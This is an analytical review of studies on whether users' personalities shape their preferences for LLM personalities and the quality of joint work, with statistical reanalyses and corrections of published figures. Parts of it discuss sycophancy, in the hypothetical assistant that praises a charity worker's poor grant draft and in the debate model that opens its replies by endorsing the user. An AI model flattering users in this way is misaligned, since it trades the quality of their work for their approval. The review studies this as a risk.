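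where s is the standard deviation of individual ratings and r is the correlation between one person's ratings on different tasks. Pooling all the standard deviations in the appendix gives an s of 1.1. If r is zero, the standard error is 0.55, and the contrast is 2.7 times as large, which would ordinarily be convincing. If r is 0.3, the standard error is 0.76. The contrast is then only 2.0 times as large, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 3 points. Some correlation seems likely, because people differ in how freely they give high marks.

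The four temperaments form six possible pairs, of which Rationals and Idealists differed most. The paper gives no sign that the researchers predicted this. If temperament had no effect, the largest of the six differences would still average about 0.8 points with uncorrelated ratings, and about one study in 30 would find a difference of 1.5 points or more. With a correlation of 0.3, the average would be 1.1 points, and about one study in five would find a difference that large. Nobody has published the actual correlation, so the result could be anything from fairly surprising to unremarkable.

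Guardians and Artisans had weak average preferences between the models, which counts in the study's favour. Rationals and Idealists differ only on the thinking-feeling scale, while Keirsey's other two temperaments, Guardians and Artisans, each include both thinking and feeling types. If that scale is what affects people's choice of model, preferences within each of these two mixed groups should largely cancel out. This explanation was made after the results were known, and weak preferences would also be expected if personality had no effect. But it also implies that agreeable users should have tended to rate Claude 3.5 higher relative to GPT-4, because agreeableness is the Big Five trait that overlaps most with the thinking-feeling scale.

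### Figures that don't match

Several numbers in the paper's text disagree with its appendix:

- The text has Idealists rating Claude 3.5 higher on all tasks, but in information retrieval both models averaged 4.5.
- The text gives the Rationals' average for Claude 3.5 as 3.7. The appendix gives 3.56.
- The text has Rationals rating GPT-4 up to 1.5 points higher in data analysis. In the appendix, the gap there is 1.0, and the 1.5-point gap is in information retrieval.
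- The text gives the overall averages as 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude 3.5. The appendix gives 3.86 and 3.78, so the gap is 0.08 points instead of 0.02.

At least one of the reported standard deviations is impossible. For Rationals who used Claude 3.5 in data analysis, the appendix lists an average of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 2.30. Four whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 average 2.75 only if they add up to 11, and the most spread-out set that does is 5, 4, 1 and 1, which has a standard deviation of 2.06. By the usual formula, ten more of the 32 standard deviations can't come from four whole-number ratings, though most are less than 0.1 away from a possible value.

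None of these errors changes which model each temperament rated higher overall. Replacing 2.30 with 2.06 raises the Rationals' effect size only from 0.60 to 0.62. But a third of the printed standard deviations can't be right, which casts some doubt on the averages beside them, and every recalculation here uses both. Checking them would require the 128 individual ratings.

### The researchers' own caveats

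Yunusov and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were mostly university students, and that ratings of helpfulness depend on people's expectations and experience with chatbots. They also acknowledge that personality is a spectrum, and that testing two models reveals little about others. They write that adding a model would take 32 more participants, but with four people per temperament, as in their own design, it would take 16. The size of these groups limits what they can conclude about temperament, which is a more serious problem than any of the limitations they list, but they don't mention it as one.

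The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both have long been superseded, so even a firmly established preference between them wouldn't help anyone choose a model now. To remain useful, a result would have to concern a feature of their behaviour that later models might share, such as warmth or precision, and comparing two whole models can't isolate such a feature.

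### Replications and related experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants. *Towards Personalized LLMs*, a longer work in Brock University's repository, reports a study with the same design, tasks, models, number of participants and conclusions, so it is evidently another account of the same 32 students.

The closest later test is an experiment by Abukar and colleagues with three styles of GPT-4.1. The researchers calculated each person's extraversion relative to their conscientiousness and compared this with their ratings of the extraverted and conscientious styles. People who leaned towards extraversion were relatively more willing to trust the extraverted style and delegate to it (p = 0.019). The overall ratings showed the same tendency, but it was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

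This is better evidence of a trait-by-behaviour interaction, because each person used both styles (though on different tasks) and the underlying model stayed the same. But it isn't direct evidence about Rationals and Idealists, because the thinking-feeling scale that separates them is closer to agreeableness, which Abukar and colleagues didn't test in this way.

The researchers tested whether extraversion and conscientiousness predicted how people conversed, including how long their messages were and how many questions they asked, and found no clear relationship after correcting for the number of tests. This is mild evidence against the idea that personality affects ratings by changing what people type, although with 26 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

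Experiments on matching a model's personality to the user's have had mixed results. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026), participants talked to two chatbots with different personalities and felt closer to the one that resembled them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reported weak effects or none. Neither result would confirm or refute a difference between two particular commercial models.

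### What a larger study would need

The study by Yunusov and colleagues is a reason to test whether people who favour thinking and people who favour feeling get on better with different models, but it is too small to estimate the size of the difference well. If a person's ratings have a correlation of 0.3, a contrast in a study of this size has to reach about 1.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true contrast were half that, any significant result would be at least twice the true size.

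Researchers using the same design would need about 32 people for each combination of temperament and model, or 128 Rationals and Idealists in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of 0.75 points. A within-subjects design would probably need fewer. Measuring agreeableness on a continuous scale would let them include people of every temperament. They should also record whether each answer was correct, separately from user satisfaction, so that a few spreadsheet errors aren't mistaken for a difference in personality.

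## Whether users prefer a model that resembles them in personality or in opinion

People tend to like others who resemble them, which social psychologists call similarity-attraction. If this extends to machines, users should be most satisfied with a model whose prompted personality is close to their own. The rival hypothesis, complementarity, predicts that people prefer their opposites, so that a talkative person wants a good listener. If either were true, it would be a reason to give different people different models, but experiments with language models so far support neither very well. Most users seem to prefer the same style whatever their personality, and in the largest experiment, resemblance mattered in opinion but not in personality.

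### The first computer experiments

Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, used a personality test to class 48 people as dominant or submissive, then had each person solve a problem with a computer that behaved in one of those two ways. The dominant computer made assertions and gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive computer asked questions and made suggestions, expressed low confidence and always went second. Both gave the same information, in replies the researchers had written in advance.

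People whose computer resembled them were more satisfied with the interaction, thought the computer more competent and were happier with their own performance. For satisfaction, the published test statistic corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.2. The two computers got similar competence ratings overall, so each group probably rated the computer that resembled it as more competent. But the published tests only compare people whose computer resembled them with people whose computer didn't, so they don't establish each group's preference separately.

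In a follow-up with 88 people, Moon and Nass (1996), in *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change*, let the computer's personality change between two rounds of a task. Each average below comes from about 22 people:

| The computer's personality | Emotional satisfaction | Usefulness | Social attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became similar to the user's | 6.92 | 7.20 | 6.06 |
| Similar throughout | 6.07 | 5.98 | 5.12 |
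| Became dissimilar | 5.81 | 5.88 | 5.91 |

Moon and Nass concluded that people prefer computers that share their personality and like them best when the similarity develops over time. The table supports the second claim better than the first. People whose computer resembled them throughout were only slightly more satisfied than people whose computer turned into their opposite, and they rated their computer as less socially attractive. Moon and Nass don't report ratings for a computer that was dissimilar throughout, which would be the obvious comparison.

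Later experiments with Nass as co-author had conflicting results. According to Rahman and Desai, Nass and Lee found that extraverts preferred an extraverted synthetic voice, though the effect was weaker in text. Isbister and Nass found that people liked on-screen characters with a consistent personality but tended to favour characters whose personality complemented their own, the opposite of similarity-attraction.

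Research on chatbots has been just as mixed. Rahman and Desai cite one study in which customers were more engaged, and more willing to buy, when a service chatbot's extraversion matched theirs, and another in which matching a health assistant to the user's Big Five profile made no significant difference. In a third study, by Voelkel and Kaya, agreeable users especially liked a highly agreeable chatbot, but most people disliked the disagreeable one whatever their own personality. Users' personality therefore seems to have affected how much they liked the agreeable chatbot, but not which chatbot they preferred. In a doctoral thesis on the personality of conversational assistants, Voelkel also found that users' traits had minimal effects on which assistant personality they preferred.

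These results could be reconciled if the preference for a similar or complementary personality depends on the machine's role. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) takes this view, citing earlier work that found this pattern. For example, someone might want a companion like themselves but a tutor more organised than they are. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the two hypotheses hard to refute, since either result will fit some role.

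### A travel planner with three levels of personality

In Rahman and Desai's trip-planning experiment, 150 people used the low, medium or high version of GPT-4o, and the medium one got the highest average on every rating:

| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
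| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Intention to use (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |

Likeability followed the same pattern, with medians of 4.0, 4.8 and 4.3 out of 5. The medium version significantly beat the low one on all six ratings, but beat the high one only on intelligence and likeability. Some users found the low version flat. One called the high version's personality exhausting and compared it to a teenage cheerleader.

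These differences are between versions of the assistant and don't depend on who the user was. They aren't very surprising, at least at the low end, because an assistant that is low on every trait is disorganised, unfriendly, anxious and quiet, and few people would want its help planning a holiday.

To study personality match, Rahman and Desai calculated how close each user's traits were to those of the version they had used:

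match = 1 − √(sum of (P − C)² over the five traits) / √80.

P is the user's score on a trait, from 1 to 5, and C is the model's setting, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. The largest gap on a trait is 4 points, so the squared gaps across the five traits add up to at most 5 × 16 = 80. Dividing by √80 therefore keeps the match between 0 (opposite extremes on every trait) and 1 (identical).

The sample's average scores were 4.08 for openness, 3.73 for conscientiousness, 2.63 for extraversion, 4.02 for agreeableness and 3.48 for emotional stability. A user with exactly these scores differs from the medium version by 1.08, 0.73, 0.37, 1.02 and 0.48. The squares add up to 3.11, so

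match = 1 − √3.11 / √80 = 1 − 1.76 / 8.94 = 0.80.

The same user's match is 0.62 with the high version and 0.34 with the low one. Real users vary around the average, so their matches are lower but follow the same order, with medians of 0.72 for medium, 0.54 for high and 0.30 for low.

The formula favours the medium version because it sits in the middle of every scale. Nobody can be more than 2 points from it on any trait, so nobody's match with it can fall below 0.5. It is the closest of the three versions for anyone whose five scores average between 2 and 4, and the average across this sample was 3.6. A high match therefore mostly indicates that someone used the medium version, which people may have liked for other reasons.

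Across all 150 people, match correlated with every rating, from 0.23 for human-likeness to 0.30 for likeability. On its own, it explained 5% to 9% of the variation. After Rahman and Desai controlled for which version people had used, match explained only a further 0.9% to 2.5% of the variation in the five ratings they give figures for. The increase was significant only for trust (p = 0.049), and this result is doubtful because they also give p = 0.084 for the coefficient itself, whereas the two tests would agree in an ordinary regression.

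Rahman and Desai also concluded that some traits matter more than others, and advised designers to concentrate on extraversion and emotional stability. The medium version's popularity could explain this too. The table gives the distance between the average user and each version, followed by the correlation across all users between distance on that trait and likeability:

| Trait | Medium | High | Low | Correlation with likeability |
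|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.08 | 0.92 | 3.08 | −0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 1.02 | 0.98 | 3.02 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.73 | 1.27 | 2.73 | −0.29 |
| Extraversion | 0.37 | 2.37 | 1.63 | −0.27 |
| Emotional stability | 0.48 | 1.52 | 2.48 | −0.23 |

On openness and agreeableness, the average user was about equally far from the medium and high versions, so distance on these traits can't reflect that people liked the medium version more than the high one. On the other three traits, which have the stronger correlations, the average user was clearly closest to the medium version. We would expect this pattern even if no user cared whether the model's personality matched their own. The traits divide the same way for perceived intelligence, the other rating on which the medium version significantly beat the high one.

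The researchers then used an algorithm to sort users into three groups by their distances from the model. The "well-aligned" group gave the best ratings, but 48 of its 62 members had used the medium version. Almost all members of the second group had used the high version (36 of 39), and almost all of the third had used the low version (48 of 49), so comparing the groups mostly repeats the comparison between versions.

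Users' comments don't settle the matter either. Rahman and Desai give an example of a good match in which a user of the medium version wrote that its personality "meshed with mine". But that user's score was 0.65, below the median for people who used that version.

### A thousand conversations about a controversial topic

In the largest experiment, reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) varied the model's personality and opinion separately. They recruited 1,000 people to represent the UK population. Each person answered 12 questions about their extraversion and four about their views on one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, animal research, or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech.

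They then discussed the topic with OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers had randomly instructed to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the motion. The conversation lasted three to five minutes and about six turns. Afterwards, participants rated the model and answered the opinion questions again. Eder and colleagues had preregistered the predictions that users would prefer extraverted models, models with a personality like theirs, and models that agreed with them.

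The instructions clearly changed the model's behaviour. On the same personality questionnaire, the extraverted version scored 5.00 for extraversion and the introverted one 1.27. Another copy of GPT-5 read 50 simulated conversations and correctly identified the personality in 47 and the opinion in all 50. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how participants perceived the model's personality. The introverted version also scored lower on agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and emotional stability, so users may have been reacting to more than its quietness.

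Opinion agreement predicted satisfaction with a standardised coefficient (β) of 0.156, meaning that satisfaction was 0.156 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in agreement. For personality match, β was −0.045, so satisfaction was slightly lower when the personalities were closer. The two effects differed significantly in strength (p = 0.012), and the results were similar for trust (0.218 for opinion and −0.069 for personality) and perceived competence (0.19 and −0.06). Even opinion agreement was a weak predictor, since squaring its β suggests that it explained about 2.4% of the variation in satisfaction.

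The regression coefficients also let us work out which model different users preferred. Eder and colleagues centred extraversion and opinion at zero, on scales from −2 to 2. For someone with a given extraversion score, the expected difference in satisfaction between the extraverted and introverted models is

0.229 − 0.183 × extraversion.

For someone with a given opinion, the expected difference between a model that argues for the motion and one that argues against it is

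−0.129 + 0.357 × opinion.

These formulas give the following preferences, in points on a five-point scale:

| User's score | Preference for the extraverted model, by extraversion | Preference for the model arguing in favour, by opinion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.41 | −0.49 |
| 0 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

People who opposed the motion preferred the model that argued against it, and supporters preferred the model that argued for it. Both preferences are more than twice their standard errors. The preference reverses at an opinion score of about 0.36, with many people scoring on either side of it.

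When the models differ in personality, almost everybody prefers the extraverted one. The preference is weaker among more extraverted users, but it reaches zero only at an extraversion score of 1.25. Judging from the published standard errors, only about 6% of participants scored higher than that, and even at the top of the scale the estimated preference for the introverted model is well within the margin of error.

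Eder and colleagues interpret the result as complementarity, because introverts were less satisfied with the introverted model than extraverts were. They suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a partner as reserved as themselves. This is a reasonable explanation for the interaction, but satisfaction showed complementarity only in a weak sense, since introverts gained most from an outgoing model but extraverts didn't clearly prefer a quiet one.

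The trust results support complementarity slightly better. The estimated preference switches from the extraverted to the introverted model at an extraversion score of about 0.29, close to the middle of the scale. At a score of −1, people trusted the extraverted model more by 0.30 points, which is statistically significant. At a score of 1, they trusted the introverted model more by 0.16 points, but this difference is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the preference may reverse but the study doesn't establish that it does.

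The article is inconsistent about whether people preferred the extraverted model overall. In the text, average satisfaction is 3.60 for the extraverted model and 3.37 for the introverted one, and the difference is reported as non-significant (p = 0.064). In the appendix's regression table, almost the same difference is reported as significant at the 0.1% level. The table is almost certainly right, since a gap of 0.23 points is about 3.5 standard errors with this many people. The standard error is about 0.065, so someone may have copied it in place of the p-value.

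*Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), a later study with voice assistants, found a similar pattern. Users' extraversion was not significantly related to how much they liked the first agent they met (a correlation of 0.12 among 146 people). Among the 68 people who met an introverted agent, however, more extraverted users liked it more (a correlation of 0.28).

The researchers took this as a preference for dissimilar agents in that group. But extraverts could like the introverted agent more than introverts do and still prefer an extraverted agent. The pattern is also uncertain, because the overall figure implies a correlation close to zero for extraverted agents, and by my rough calculation the difference between the two groups isn't quite significant.

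### Persuasive models that change few minds

Participants in the experiment by Eder and colleagues found a model more persuasive when it agreed with them. Someone whose opinion was one point from neutral rated the model on their side about half a point more persuasive than the opposing model. Yet participants seemed to change their minds more when the model disagreed with them.

The regression for opinions after the conversation gives the average movement towards the model's position:

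| Starting view | Model arguing in favour | Model arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the model by one point | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Neutral | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Agreed with the model by one point | 0.00 | 0.11 |

One possible reason is that people who already agree have less room to move on the scale. Eder and colleagues doubt this, because only 3% of participants had reached the end of it. That figure probably understates the problem, because an opinion score is the average of four answers. Someone can give the most extreme answer to two of the questions, and so have no room to move on those, without being at the end of the overall scale.

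Still, a lack of room to move on the scale can't explain all the results in the table. People who disagreed with the model had more room than neutral participants, but neutral participants could have moved two points towards either model and moved only about 0.2 on average.

A more serious alternative is regression to the mean. Some people who score 1 on a short questionnaire hold a milder view and happened to answer strongly that day. If they answer again ten minutes later, their average score will be closer to the middle, even if nothing has happened in between. This drift looks like persuasion among people who disagree with the model, and it hides persuasion among people who agree with it.

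A small drift would be enough. Suppose people one point from neutral would have drifted back by 0.15 points without any conversation, which would happen if the two sets of answers correlated at about 0.85. Subtracting this from the first row of the table gives 0.23 and 0.17 for people who disagreed with the model, and adding it to the last row gives 0.15 and 0.26 for people who agreed. The models would then have moved everyone by about the same amount.

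Every participant talked to a model, so we don't know how far opinions would have drifted without a conversation. Finding out would require a control group that only answered the questions twice. We can still compare people who started with the same opinion but talked to different models, since regression to the mean affects both groups equally. Their opinions ended up 0.3 to 0.5 points apart. So the models did influence people, but the experiment can't show that they influenced opponents more than supporters.

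Users rated a model that shared their opinion as much more persuasive, but there is no sign that it changed their views more. A high persuasiveness rating may largely reflect agreement, which is one reason users' preference for models that agree with them is a risk as well as a finding about satisfaction.

### Whether a short debate resembles collaboration

The advantage of opinion agreement over personality match was found in a task that was entirely about opinions. If someone asks a model to count the car loans in a spreadsheet, there may be no opinion to share. The closest thing to agreement would be accepting the user's plan, and users might like this less if the plan fails.

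Debate may also exaggerate the appeal of an extraverted model. Participants had to keep a conversation going for at least three minutes, which is harder with a reserved partner, and they had nothing to produce at the end. Someone who wants a working formula may be happy with a model that gives it in one line.

Users may also enjoy an agreeing model's praise more than the shared opinion. In the sample conversation that Eder and colleagues print, the agreeing model opens nearly every reply by enthusiastically endorsing what the user has just written. In a collaborative task, a model could praise the user's contribution while disagreeing about what to do next, but no version of the model in this experiment separates praise from agreement.

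Rahman and Desai's trip-planning task is closer to ordinary collaboration. Their conversations averaged more than 23 turns, and 130 of the 150 users worked through all seven planning steps in the ten minutes allowed. But Rahman and Desai didn't vary whether the model agreed with the user's choices, so we can't compare the effects of opinion and personality on that task. We also don't know whether users would have preferred a moderate personality in the debates, because Eder and colleagues tested only the two extremes. Both studies lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether people come to prefer a personality as they get used to it.

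### Cooperation in a repeated game

The best recent evidence that users prefer a model that resembles them comes from behaviour in a game. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 42 students at a Chinese university who each played against five versions of GPT-4o. The researchers who collected the data had instructed each version to be extremely high in a different Big Five trait.

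In each of six rounds, the student could talk to the model before both chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 2 points each. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other got none. If both defected, neither got any. Defecting against a cooperative partner earned the most points, so each side had a reason to persuade the other to cooperate.

Zhang and colleagues measured match as the student's own score on the trait that the model displayed. They compared each student's cooperation with a model to that student's average across all five models, so a student who cooperated with every model wouldn't count as evidence for matching. Cooperation rose by 3.0 percentage points for each standard deviation of match (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.0, p = 0.036).

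The effect is small and uncertain. An increase of three percentage points is about one extra act of cooperation every five or six games. Zhang and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. A match had no detectable effect on whether students did what they had said they would do.

The model's own personality made a much larger difference. Students cooperated in 72% of rounds with the agreeable model and 56% with the extraverted one. Part of the reason may be that personality also changed how the models played. The agreeable model cooperated in 89% of rounds and the extraverted one in 72%, so students may have cooperated more with the agreeable model because they liked its manner or because they noticed that it rarely defected.

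Cooperation is also different from satisfaction. Someone could enjoy talking to a model and still take advantage of its trust, or find it tiresome and cooperate for the points. And because every model was high in its trait, we can't learn from the game whether introverts would cooperate more with an introverted model. Research on how personality pairings affect the quality of joint work also needs to be separated from research on satisfaction, since better work doesn't necessarily mean happier users.

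### How to tell the explanations apart

Similarity, complementarity and a style that everyone prefers make different predictions, but a distance score mixes them together. The squared distance between a user's trait P and a model's trait C is

(P − C)² = P² − 2PC + C².

The P² term depends only on the user, so it can reflect some people's tendency to rate everything higher. The C² term depends only on the model, so it can reflect a style that everyone likes. Only the product PC depends on both, but a correlation between distance and satisfaction could come from any of the three terms.

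It would be better to estimate them separately:

satisfaction = a + b₁P + b₂P² + c₁C + c₂C² + dPC.

If users prefer some intermediate level of the trait, c₂ is negative, and the best level for a given user is

C* = −(c₁ + dP) / (2c₂).

If everyone prefers the same style, d is zero and C* is the same for all users. Under similarity-attraction, d is positive and C* rises with the user's trait, P. If the ideal model were an exact copy of its user, C* would rise by one point for each point of P. Under complementarity, d is negative and C* falls as P rises. A statistically significant d matters little if C* barely changes across the range of P where most users lie.

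Estimating C* requires at least three levels of the model's personality. Rahman and Desai used three, but changed all five traits together. Eder and colleagues intended to change only extraversion, but they used two levels and the other traits changed too. A better experiment would vary one trait over three or more levels and keep the content of the answers as constant as possible.

The interaction is likely to be small. Eder and colleagues found one for satisfaction that was only about 2.1 times its standard error with 1,000 people. A study with the same design would need about 1,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, though a within-subjects design would probably need fewer.

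To compare personality with opinion fairly, researchers would need to vary both while the user and model make something together, such as a trip itinerary, a piece of code or an essay. The model could agree or disagree with the user's first plan, in a reserved or outgoing manner, and the plan could be sound for half the users and flawed for the other half. If people were more satisfied with a model that agreed even when their plan was flawed, that would be much stronger evidence that opinion agreement matters in collaboration than results from a debate.

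## User satisfaction versus the quality of the joint work

A charity worker might write a grant application with an assistant that never objects. She wants to open with two pages on the charity's history. The assistant calls this a strong choice and polishes her sentences. She enjoys the afternoon and rates the assistant 5 out of 5. The funder, who has 80 applications to read, gives up before learning what the money is for. Another assistant might have told her to put the project first. She would have spent an hour rewriting and rated that assistant 3, but she might have got the grant.

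Her rating is honest, but she gave it before the funder replied, and she judged the draft by the same standards that made her start with the history. Users are better judges when they can see the work fail, as with a broken spreadsheet formula. In persuasive writing or design, other people decide whether the work is good, often long after the conversation. A trait that predicts satisfaction may therefore not predict output quality.

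Most experiments on users' personality measure only satisfaction. The main exception is *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2026), in which people made advertisements with AI agents that had randomly assigned personalities, and strangers rated the ads. Some pairings of user and AI personality were associated with worse ads, but no individual pairing clearly affected how users rated the teamwork. People may therefore work in a bad pairing without noticing, but the evidence for this is limited because the test for teamwork was much less sensitive than the test for ad quality.

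### Forty minutes with a randomly chosen personality

In October 2024, Ju and Aral had 1,258 people in the US each make ads with an agent built on GPT-4o. Users had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a real think tank's annual report, with $100 bonuses for good and plentiful work. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the model to choose whether to wait, send a message, edit the ad's text, choose an image or generate a new one. Users could do the same things, and only they could submit a finished ad. The researchers told users only afterwards whether their partner was a human or an AI.

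Each agent was prompted to be high or low in each Big Five trait, with the level chosen at random separately for each trait. This gives 32 possible personalities. Only about 39 people worked with each one, but the comparison for a single trait uses everyone, with around 629 people on each side. The design also separates the effects of the traits from one another, unlike Rahman and Desai's trip-planning experiment.

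The teams made 7,266 ads, almost six per person. Nearly 1,200 other people then rated 40 ads each, giving every ad at least three ratings. They judged on seven-point scales whether the text was clear and engaging, whether the image was appealing, and whether they would be likely to click. These raters hadn't talked to the agents, so they couldn't rate an ad higher just because its maker had enjoyed the conversation.

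### A regression with 25 interactions

Five user traits and five AI traits make 25 possible pairings. Ju and Aral estimated them all together:

quality = Σ bᵢHᵢ + Σ cⱼAⱼ + Σ dᵢⱼHᵢAⱼ.

Hᵢ is the user's score on trait i, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Aⱼ is 1 if the agent was high in trait j and 0 if it was low. There are five b's, five c's and 25 d's. Each d is a trait-by-behaviour interaction like those described earlier, but for output quality instead of satisfaction. For the ratings, the published version uses ordinal logit, a regression for ordered categories that predicts the odds of a higher rating.

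Because 25 tests would probably produce at least one significant result by chance, Ju and Aral used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. For 25 tests, a researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.002, the second with 0.004, the third with 0.006 and so on. The largest p-value below its own threshold counts as significant, along with every smaller one.

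For an index combining the three ratings, Ju and Aral highlight three pairings, all of them harmful. The table gives the size of each interaction in standard deviations (SD) of quality:

| User's trait | Agent's trait | Lowest versus highest possible user | Typical low versus typical high user | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | −0.39 | −0.16 | < 0.001 |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | −0.29 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
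| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.049 |

The third column follows the published coefficients, which compare someone with the lowest possible trait score to someone with the highest. Few people have such extreme scores. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), a companion paper, reports that the participants' average conscientiousness was 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so a score of 0 would be more than four standard deviations below average.

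The fourth column makes a more ordinary comparison, between people one standard deviation below and above the average. For extraversion, whose standard deviation was 0.21, the interaction shrinks to 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so this is roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. That isn't trivial, given that replacing a human partner with an AI raised ratings of the text by 0.32 points in the companion paper.

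### Who does better with which agent

Ju and Aral found a negative interaction between user extraversion and agent conscientiousness, which means that choosing a conscientious agent over an unconscientious one had a less favourable effect on ad quality for extraverts than for introverts. This doesn't establish their claim that extraverts with conscientious agents produced the lowest-quality ads. The coefficient would be just as negative if conscientious agents helped introverts and made no difference to extraverts.

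Averaged across all users, conscientious agents lowered text quality (p < 0.01) and extraverted agents raised it (p < 0.05). So conscientious agents probably harmed extraverts' text, but an unconscientious agent might also have been the better choice for most other users.

To choose an agent for a particular person, we would have to add up several coefficients. The effect of making the agent conscientious is

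c_C + d_OC·O + d_CC·C + d_EC·E + d_AC·A + d_NC·N,

where O, C, E, A and N are that person's five scores. The interactions pull in different directions. Extraverts did relatively badly with conscientious agents, while conscientious users and users high in openness produced relatively good text with them. Many people are both extraverted and conscientious, and no single pairing tells us which agent would suit them.

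MIT Sloan's press release *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) also presents interactions as if they were rankings. It lists extraverts with extraverted agents and conscientious people with conscientious agents among the pairings that produced the highest-rated text or images.

The experiment also had no ordinary assistant for comparison, since every agent was high or low in all five traits. A harmful effect of high conscientiousness is therefore also a benefit of low conscientiousness, so the title's claim that pairing "improves" collaboration is defensible. But the best pairing might produce worse ads than GPT-4o with no personality instructions. Rahman and Desai's users liked the moderate version of their trip planner best, and Ju and Aral didn't test a moderate agent.

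### What users thought of the teamwork

After the task, users answered 35 questions about six aspects of the collaboration. Communication, coordination and balance of contributions formed a task score, while mutual support, effort and cohesion formed a social score. These answers only approximate satisfaction, because a user can find a partner well coordinated but still find it dull.

Conscientious and agreeable users reported better teamwork on both scores, and neurotic users reported worse teamwork on the task score. These are main effects, like the general liking for AI in the surveys described earlier. Different user traits predicted the quality of the ads' text, which was better among more open users and worse among more extraverted ones.

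No pairing had a significant effect on either teamwork score after correction. If the harmful pairings really left teamwork ratings unchanged, users' ratings would be a poor guide to which agent helps them work well.

However, the test would have missed most effects. About 85% of participants completed the final survey, or roughly 1,070 people, and each gave only one set of answers. The standard error of an interaction with extraversion, in standard deviations of the teamwork score, is then about

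1 / (√1,070 × 0.21 × 0.5) = 0.29,

where 0.21 and 0.5 are the standard deviations of the user's trait and the agent's. To pass the correction as the only significant result out of 25, an effect would have to be about 3.1 standard errors, or 0.9 standard deviations. An effect on teamwork of 0.39, the size of the largest effect on ad quality, would almost always go undetected. The quality estimates are more precise because each user made several ads and each ad had several raters.

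Ju and Aral acknowledge that the teamwork analysis is underpowered. They also tested all 25 interactions jointly, which can detect many small effects without identifying any of them. The joint test was significant for the social score (p = 0.022) but not for the task score. A second test, which analysed the components of the social score together, gave p = 0.004. Pairings therefore probably affect how supportive or cohesive the teamwork feels, but it is unknown which pairings do so, or whether they are the ones that damage the ads.

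The companion paper has better evidence that output can differ even when teamwork ratings do not. It compares people who worked with an AI to people who worked with another human on the same task. Those with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per person, with better text and worse images. But in an early version of the paper, Ju and Aral found no significant difference in how the two groups rated their teamwork, and warned that surveys may miss real differences in how people collaborate.

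Friendly conversation was also linked to text ratings differently in the two groups. Ju and Aral used a language model to classify messages, then compared people by the share that were social or emotional. In human pairs, the expected text rating was 0.27 points higher for a person who sent only such messages than for one who sent none, though this difference was only marginally significant. In human-AI teams, it was 0.42 points lower. Chatting might waste time with a partner who doesn't need encouragement. But Ju and Aral didn't assign people to chat, and those who were already struggling may have done more of it.

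### Did the harmful agents push back less?

Ju and Aral suggest that assertive or determined users need a partner who questions their plans. An agreeable agent goes along with a conscientious user's idea, and a conscientious agent efficiently carries out an extravert's plan without asking whether it is good. They also suggest that work with neurotic users becomes less stable and that the agent again offers little resistance. If they are right, the agents failed in the same way as the charity worker's assistant.

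To look for this in the transcripts, Ju and Aral had a language model label the messages. They compared each harmful pairing with the same sort of user working with an agent low in the relevant trait:

| Pairing | Behaviour of the agent | High-trait agent | Low-trait agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted user, conscientious agent | Questioning | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Extraverted user, conscientious agent | Supportiveness | 38.2% | 37.6% |
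| Conscientious user, agreeable agent | Pushing back | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Conscientious user, agreeable agent | Taking orders | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| Neurotic user, conscientious agent | Pushing back | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Neurotic user, conscientious agent | Taking orders | 11.4% | 10.9% |

All six differences are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny. The gap in pushing back is about one message in a thousand, and the larger gap in taking orders is one message in 200. In the early version of the companion paper, people in human-AI teams sent about 35 messages each. If the agents sent a similar number, most conversations wouldn't contain an extra instance of either behaviour. Such small differences seem unlikely to noticeably worsen the ads.

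The account also fits the other results poorly, because conscientious users produced better text with conscientious agents. Ju and Aral describe these users as disciplined and goal-directed, so conscientious agents should harm them if the agents do harm by carrying out determined users' plans too readily. A conscientious colleague may well object to a bad plan instead of carrying it out.

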